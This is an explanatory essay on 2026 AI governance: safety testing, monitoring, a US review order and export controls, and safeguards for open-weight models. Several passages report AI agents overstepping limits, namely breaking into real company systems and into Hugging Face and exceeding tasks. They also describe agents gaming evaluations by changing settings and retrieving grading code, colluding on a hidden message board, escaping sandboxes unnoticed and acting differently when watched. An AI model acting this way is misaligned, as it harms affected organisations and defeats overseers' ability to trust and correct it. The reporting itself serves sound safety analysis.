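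The post's main criticism is that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the model's choices changed. The audit is still informative if the model mentioned its suspicion and carried on, but it makes the model look safer than it is if the model dropped a harmful plan because somebody might be watching. Anthropic's August Risk Report calls undetected, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

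A model can also mistake reality for a test, and may then do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left Claude connected. Developers therefore want models that behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested, and Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles.

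The remaining argument, that safeguards would catch a misbehaving model, often relies on other AI systems that read the model's actions and reasoning. AISI found that this monitoring is getting less reliable. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, monitors have less to read. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

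AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so monitoring still works best when misbehaviour takes a lot of effort.

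Given these findings, a good result on a safety test is weaker evidence than it used to be, and release conditions depend on good results. A bad result is still good evidence of a problem, because few models would fail a safety test on purpose. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, says that some properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than expected.

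### Harm before release

A condition on release also cannot prevent harm that occurs before release. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

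The agents were taking part in a company's own test, so a rule that began at release would not have covered them. They also did damage inside the company. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents went on to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. If agents can change a test's settings, its results are poor evidence for any later decision about release. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

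Anthropic had this problem too. One of the four Claude break-ins involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in, then searched 481 million and found no further cases as serious as the four.

When AISI tested Mythos 5, the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was AISI's normal practice at the time.

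AISI responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing the design of its tests. Here testing itself was conditional, and the condition worked as intended, since the tests stopped until the safeguards were in place. But for about two months AISI could produce less of the evidence that release decisions depend on.

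Internal use matters more as companies keep stronger models to themselves. Data Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the newest scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The public can't misuse such a model through an app, but somebody could steal its weights, and the model could act badly on the company's network or pass hidden faults on to the models it helps to train.

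The existing rules for this stage mostly concern reporting. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. The model may have been in use for weeks by then. California's summaries typically arrive every three months. Neither would have prevented something like the Hugging Face attack, which took place within a single month.

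An effective condition would have to apply before the model starts work. Anthropic already had one for Mythos Preview, which its staff could use only after a 24-hour review of the danger to internal systems. The August Risk Report describes a review process before internal use. Companies could also require proof that a test environment is isolated, a monitor that can stop agents while they run, and a named person with the authority to shut the work down. These measures don't slow a public release, so companies have less commercial reason to resist them than to resist a pause.

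### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a condition that would apply even earlier, to the training of stronger models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next step. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

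Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model reads huge amounts of text and learns to predict each next token. At every position it gives a probability to each possible token. Testers then take text that the model hasn't seen and look at the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the loss is the average of −ln p:

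loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity it would have if it had given each right token a probability of 1/4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as it fell. The measure also largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because testers compute it on a raw model that only predicts text. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times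 faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens in its own way and tests on its own data. A given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular danger, such as the ability to design a virus. The measure leaves out progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because some of what people write is impossible to predict.

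Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

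Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen and colleagues agree, pointing out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would be terrible at predicting ordinary text. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

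Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is his most serious objection, because it means a company could obey the limit honestly and still end up with a more dangerous model.

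He would keep the loss measurement but also measure the finished model's ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would close the most obvious loopholes but bring back the problems that perplexity avoids, since finished models can recognise tests and Anthropic has already had to rewrite its definition of automated research. Larsen and colleagues reach a similar compromise. They judged a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, to be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

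Neither company says what would allow developers to pass a limit. Pachocki says people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour must first reach a concrete milestone, but he doesn't specify one. If AISI is right that models are becoming harder to monitor, that milestone may be getting harder to reach, and a company that took the condition seriously might have to wait a long time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also rejects an indefinite stop. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and that limit the pace of AI development enough to prevent AI from fully taking it over. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could check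 a loss figure against the company's records, which nobody outside can do now, but a common limit would require such evaluators at every company that agreed to it.

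## What happens when a government reviews or withdraws a model?

Safety frameworks leave the final release decision to the developer. In June 2026 the US government began taking part in that decision. It started a voluntary review of new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another.

### Executive Order 14409

US officials had tested unreleased models before. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a government standards institute access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

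On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate review for models that are good at hacking. The original proposal gave the government 90 days with each model, but the final version allows 30. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, says the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive.

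The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and choose a threshold.
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
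3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

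Classifying the tests keeps attack methods secret and makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. But a developer then can't work out for itself whether a model qualifies, and has to ask. PBS quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order describes the NSA's decision too vaguely. The Congressional Research Service says that major developers could decline to take part, and that the review may be too short to find every risk.

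The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which had been the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House said in a social media post that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the clause applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

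### Nineteen days without Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview |
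| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

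The letter barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they were in the United States. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to know each user's citizenship, which an email address and a payment card don't show. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

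Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Both were off by midnight, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Verified access offered a way to restore part of the service. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners of Anthropic from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a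 licence for either model, Cybersecurity News (2026) reports.

The withdrawal also took a powerful tool away from defenders, as Project Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access for at least two weeks. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the remaining partners, including those abroad.

### Was the danger new?

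The government's public explanation was brief. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the company refused and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Cybersecurity News reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns about jailbreaks.

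Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It warned that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, but found that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon researchers' report.

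Anthropic has the better evidence about what the Amazon researchers obtained, because it named the models it compared and the government has published no technical case in reply. But that comparison doesn't fully address what else a jailbreak might reach. Someone who got much further past Fable 5's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5, which weaker models lack. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, eventually. Officials learned of a bypass three days after launch, so they could reasonably have wondered how long a universal one would take.

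It's harder to explain why officials then lifted the controls. Anthropic's new classifier targeted the reported technique, and if that technique was the whole problem, weaker models already posed the same problem. Officials may have learned something reassuring during two weeks of joint work with Anthropic, which included CAISI's tests of the safeguards, but they haven't published it.

The way the government decided also weakens its case. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities.

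Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says that US officials, the UK's AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. But the tests didn't end in a formal decision that the model was safe enough, so Anthropic had no approval to rely on when the government changed its mind.

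### Is using a hosted model an export?

The letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that second concern, given the models' reported abilities, but knows of no precedent for using the provision to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

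The larger difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never received the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce had told companies in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's computers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access, a power the department would hardly need a bill to grant if it already had it.

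Commerce could make two arguments in reply. The first is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on a huge number of the original model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. Rozenshtein suggests the second argument, that some individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it's a weak justification for an order that also stopped people from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as editing a letter.

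Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the controls could also apply to other cloud products that foreigners use, particularly security tools that find software flaws.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. It said that the government had requested this and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman called the limited release "bad news" on social media. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American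 Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI's agreement voluntary in name only, because Commerce had shown two weeks earlier what could happen to a company that refused. OpenAI described the preview as a "short-term step" and the best path to wider availability. Both accounts could be true, since a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for many future models has good reason to accept a twelve-day delay, whether or not anyone threatens it.

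Critics also say that the executive branch now decides which customers get access (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The order describes the selection as a collaboration with the developer.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a court filing in which the government indexed 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated between 25 June and 17 September. The messages identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists received for national security purposes. It therefore seems that the laboratories propose customers and the government approves them. This gives officials less control than picking the customers themselves, but enough to keep a particular company out.

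### A framework that the public can't read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official explained that the framework would stay private because the administration would not share something with everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

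Some of the review framework's contents have leaked, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports an exemption for cheaper open models. But much of the industry still didn't know the threshold or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the large companies that have read the rules. A small laboratory that hasn't seen them can't judge whether it needs a government review or plan a launch around one.

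On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to keep some parts secret but ask for the standards, requirements and structure of the review.

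Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework "very partly". On 30 October, the government refused to release all 30 remaining records, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

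The government argued that publishing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The government also withheld a draft executive order from May, the only record it had identified on the legal authority for the framework. The framework was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

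### Licensing without a statute

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before selling a product. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built one piece by piece, since it now sets the standard for new models, decides who may use them early and influences when everyone else can. Congress passed no law creating this system. The administration answers that participation is voluntary, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats that the order creates no licensing requirement.

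If a company declined the review, released a covered model and faced no consequences, that would support the administration's account. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened while the participants and the threshold stay secret. They can see that Anthropic lost two models within hours of a letter and that OpenAI changed its launch when officials asked. For a company planning its next release, these cases make the review close to a licensing requirement.

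Many critics nonetheless want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic said the government should have this power under a transparent and fair statutory process. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. R Street rejects using export controls for this purpose at all, because they depend on tracking physical goods and access to a model leaves nothing to track.

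The worry about political abuse stems from the Defense Department's effort, begun in February after a contract dispute, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk." The two sides were still fighting over it in court when Commerce imposed the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have removed the company. This doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of spite. Amazon's researchers did find a bypass, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. But an official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter.

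The Center for American Progress describes worse hypothetical cases. An administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other's. It could delay one company's release while approving a release from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The current secrecy would make any of these hard to detect.

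### What critics would require

Published criteria would let a company know in advance what could lead to a restriction. Mayer Brown suggests that, under existing export rules, Commerce could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and then publish a temporary control that applies to every developer. The government could keep the individual test questions classified while publishing what kinds of ability it tests for, who decides, and what a developer must do afterwards.

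Deadlines matter because a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. The order caps the government's early access at 30 days but sets no limit on how long a model must stay with trusted partners. OpenAI could only tell customers that wider access to GPT-5.6 would come "in the coming weeks". The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, so that officials would have to justify keeping a restriction.

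Court review would let a company challenge the government's decision, but the judge would need to know the government's reasons. Anthropic said the letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern. A useful law would therefore have to require a written explanation, with any secret evidence going to the judge in private. Courts are also slow compared with the 18 days the controls lasted. If criminals were already using a jailbreak, it would make sense to let officials act first and have a judge review the decision within days.

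None of these rules would determine whether a particular jailbreak is serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay published days before the withdrawal that the government's power to block a model should depend on a third-party assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An independent assessor could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and reported whether it was right. Anthropic has an interest in making withdrawals harder, but its proposal would also require it to accept a finding against its own model.

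Congress had several bills to choose from. The Center for American Progress calls the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with some of these problems, and wants a law that also includes mandatory disclosure and a possible congressional override. The Congressional Research Service points to two other proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about exports, but clearer authority over remote access would not by itself give Commerce a standard for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to withdraw.

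### Testing in the United Kingdom

The British government set up AISI as a research body, not a regulator. AISI tests models that developers agree to share, including Fable 5 before its launch, and developers decide what to do about the results. AISI therefore can't force a company to fix a dangerous model, but companies also have less to fear from sharing their models with it.

AISI also publishes many of its findings. Its December results on monitoring included unflattering figures for a new Claude model, and it has explained publicly why it paused some of its tests. In the United States, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models (Value the Markets, *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*). There are good reasons to keep a working attack secret, but they don't apply to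 every result. Publishing a test of the Amazon jailbreak, without describing the technique, would have helped outsiders judge who was right in June.

British testing also depends on decisions in Washington, because most of the leading developers are American. The June ban on foreign nationals, read literally, covered AISI's British staff. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Center for American Progress article, Conner (2026) asks whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently hasn't stopped all such sharing, since AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. It is not publicly known whether AISI needed American permission.

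## What can be done about models whose weights are public?

When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off within hours. Nobody could switch off GLM-5.3, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) published later that summer.

GLM-5.3 is also good at hacking. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) counts 50 exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells a competing product, but government testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超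 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### What a download removes

Most controls on a hosted model stop working, or only partly work, once people can run the model on their own machines.

| Control | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Live classifiers | Work only where a hosting company installs them |
| Usage monitoring | Covers only people who rent the model from a company that monitors |
| Bans and withdrawal | Stop hosted access and access to later versions, but not existing copies |
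| Identity checks | Can apply before publication or to later versions |
| Refusal training | Comes with the file, but anyone who has the file can remove it |

Removing refusals is cheap. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays an estimate from a congressional report that $4,400 was enough to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Many attackers wouldn't need to spend even that. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

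The developer therefore has the most control before publishing the weights. Afterwards, most of the work falls to hosting companies, customers and the people who defend against attacks.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

An attacker will use an altered version of an open-weight model, so a developer who tests only the original learns little about the worst case. The developer can instead build an altered version first and test what it can do.

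Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025, its researchers used reinforcement learning to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

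The altered model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High danger threshold. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing.

This is much better evidence than a list of requests the original model refused. But the result depends on how good the testers are at attacking the model, and OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most developers. Training methods also improve while the published weights stay available, so someone can apply the methods of 2027 to weights from 2025. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between the tested model and any danger threshold.

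Developers also have to be willing to run such tests and report them. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Governments can test a model even when its developer has no obligation to them. The US and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI announced the model and three days before it published the weights. This gave defenders some warning, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.

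### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Fine-tuning can easily remove a refusal because the withheld knowledge is still in the model. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed texts on biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

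The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after training.

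That is the strongest published result for any safeguard built into open weights, but the safeguard has a large gap. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look for it. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that is hard to find or takes an expert to recognise.

It's also unclear how well the result carries over to frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be able to infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The attack used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a government laboratory could use far more.

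Filtering training data looks much less promising against hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes mostly the same knowledge as fixing one, so a model trained without that knowledge would be bad at programming. In biology, filtering would also remove some texts that are useful to vaccine researchers, who might then need a separate model under trusted access.

Filters also make mistakes, and with as much training data as a frontier model uses, even a low error rate lets through many dangerous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes directing what the model learns from texts labelled as dangerous into a chosen set of weights during training, then setting those weights to zero. Some of what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous texts ends up in the same weights, so it is removed too. The paper tests this by removing knowledge of biology from a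 model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as with a common method of removing it after training. The model was tiny by current standards, so this result is little more than evidence that the idea can work.

### Training safeguards to resist removal

Another approach keeps the knowledge in the model but makes the safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the attack makes less progress. In their tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

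Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the attacker's fine-tuning set-up were enough to break the protection. Once the weights are public, an attacker can try any number of attacks, including ones the developer did not think to train against.

*Beyond the Binary* also mentions encrypting the weights so that only people with a key can modify the model, and describes all these techniques as early-stage. Even techniques that can be broken can be useful. If removing the safeguards from a model like GLM-5.3 cost $4 million instead of $4,400, most criminals couldn't afford it, although an intelligence service could. But anyone who paid could then share the altered weights, so even a high price might protect the public only briefly.

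### Waiting, and opening in steps

A developer can also keep the weights private until the model's abilities are no longer new. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, two days before GPT-5, the model was behind the company's closed ones. Meta delayed its largest Llama model and suggested it might keep its most advanced future models closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes this as an unspoken agreement among companies to release the weights of models behind the frontier and keep frontier models closed.

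The case for waiting is that a release adds less risk once others offer the same ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached on hacking tests six to seven months earlier. Although closed models already had these abilities, Anthropic had offered them only to vetted partners or behind classifiers, while Z.ai gave them to everyone with safeguards that barely worked. Developers judging whether an ability is still new should therefore ask what attackers can already get without safeguards.

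Waiting also helps only if defenders use the time. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in mid-August and planned to release the weights publicly two weeks later (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). In Project Glasswing, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw after receiving the report. If a partner found a flaw on the first day, a patch might have been ready when the weights came out, but few users would have installed it by then.

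A release can be staged by parts of the system as well as by groups of people. A developer might first publish the documentation and test results, then offer hosted access, then release a smaller version and finally the full weights. The Asian Development Bank's foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) warns that requiring every component to be open may invite misuse. The developer can stop at any point before releasing the full weights, so the tests with the strictest pass marks should come just before that release.

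### Licences and hosting companies

A licence can still forbid some uses of a model after its weights are public. Meta's licence for Llama banned military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the model for military purposes. Licences work much better on companies that have lawyers and something to lose than on ransomware gangs, which would ignore them. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a big American company would probably comply.

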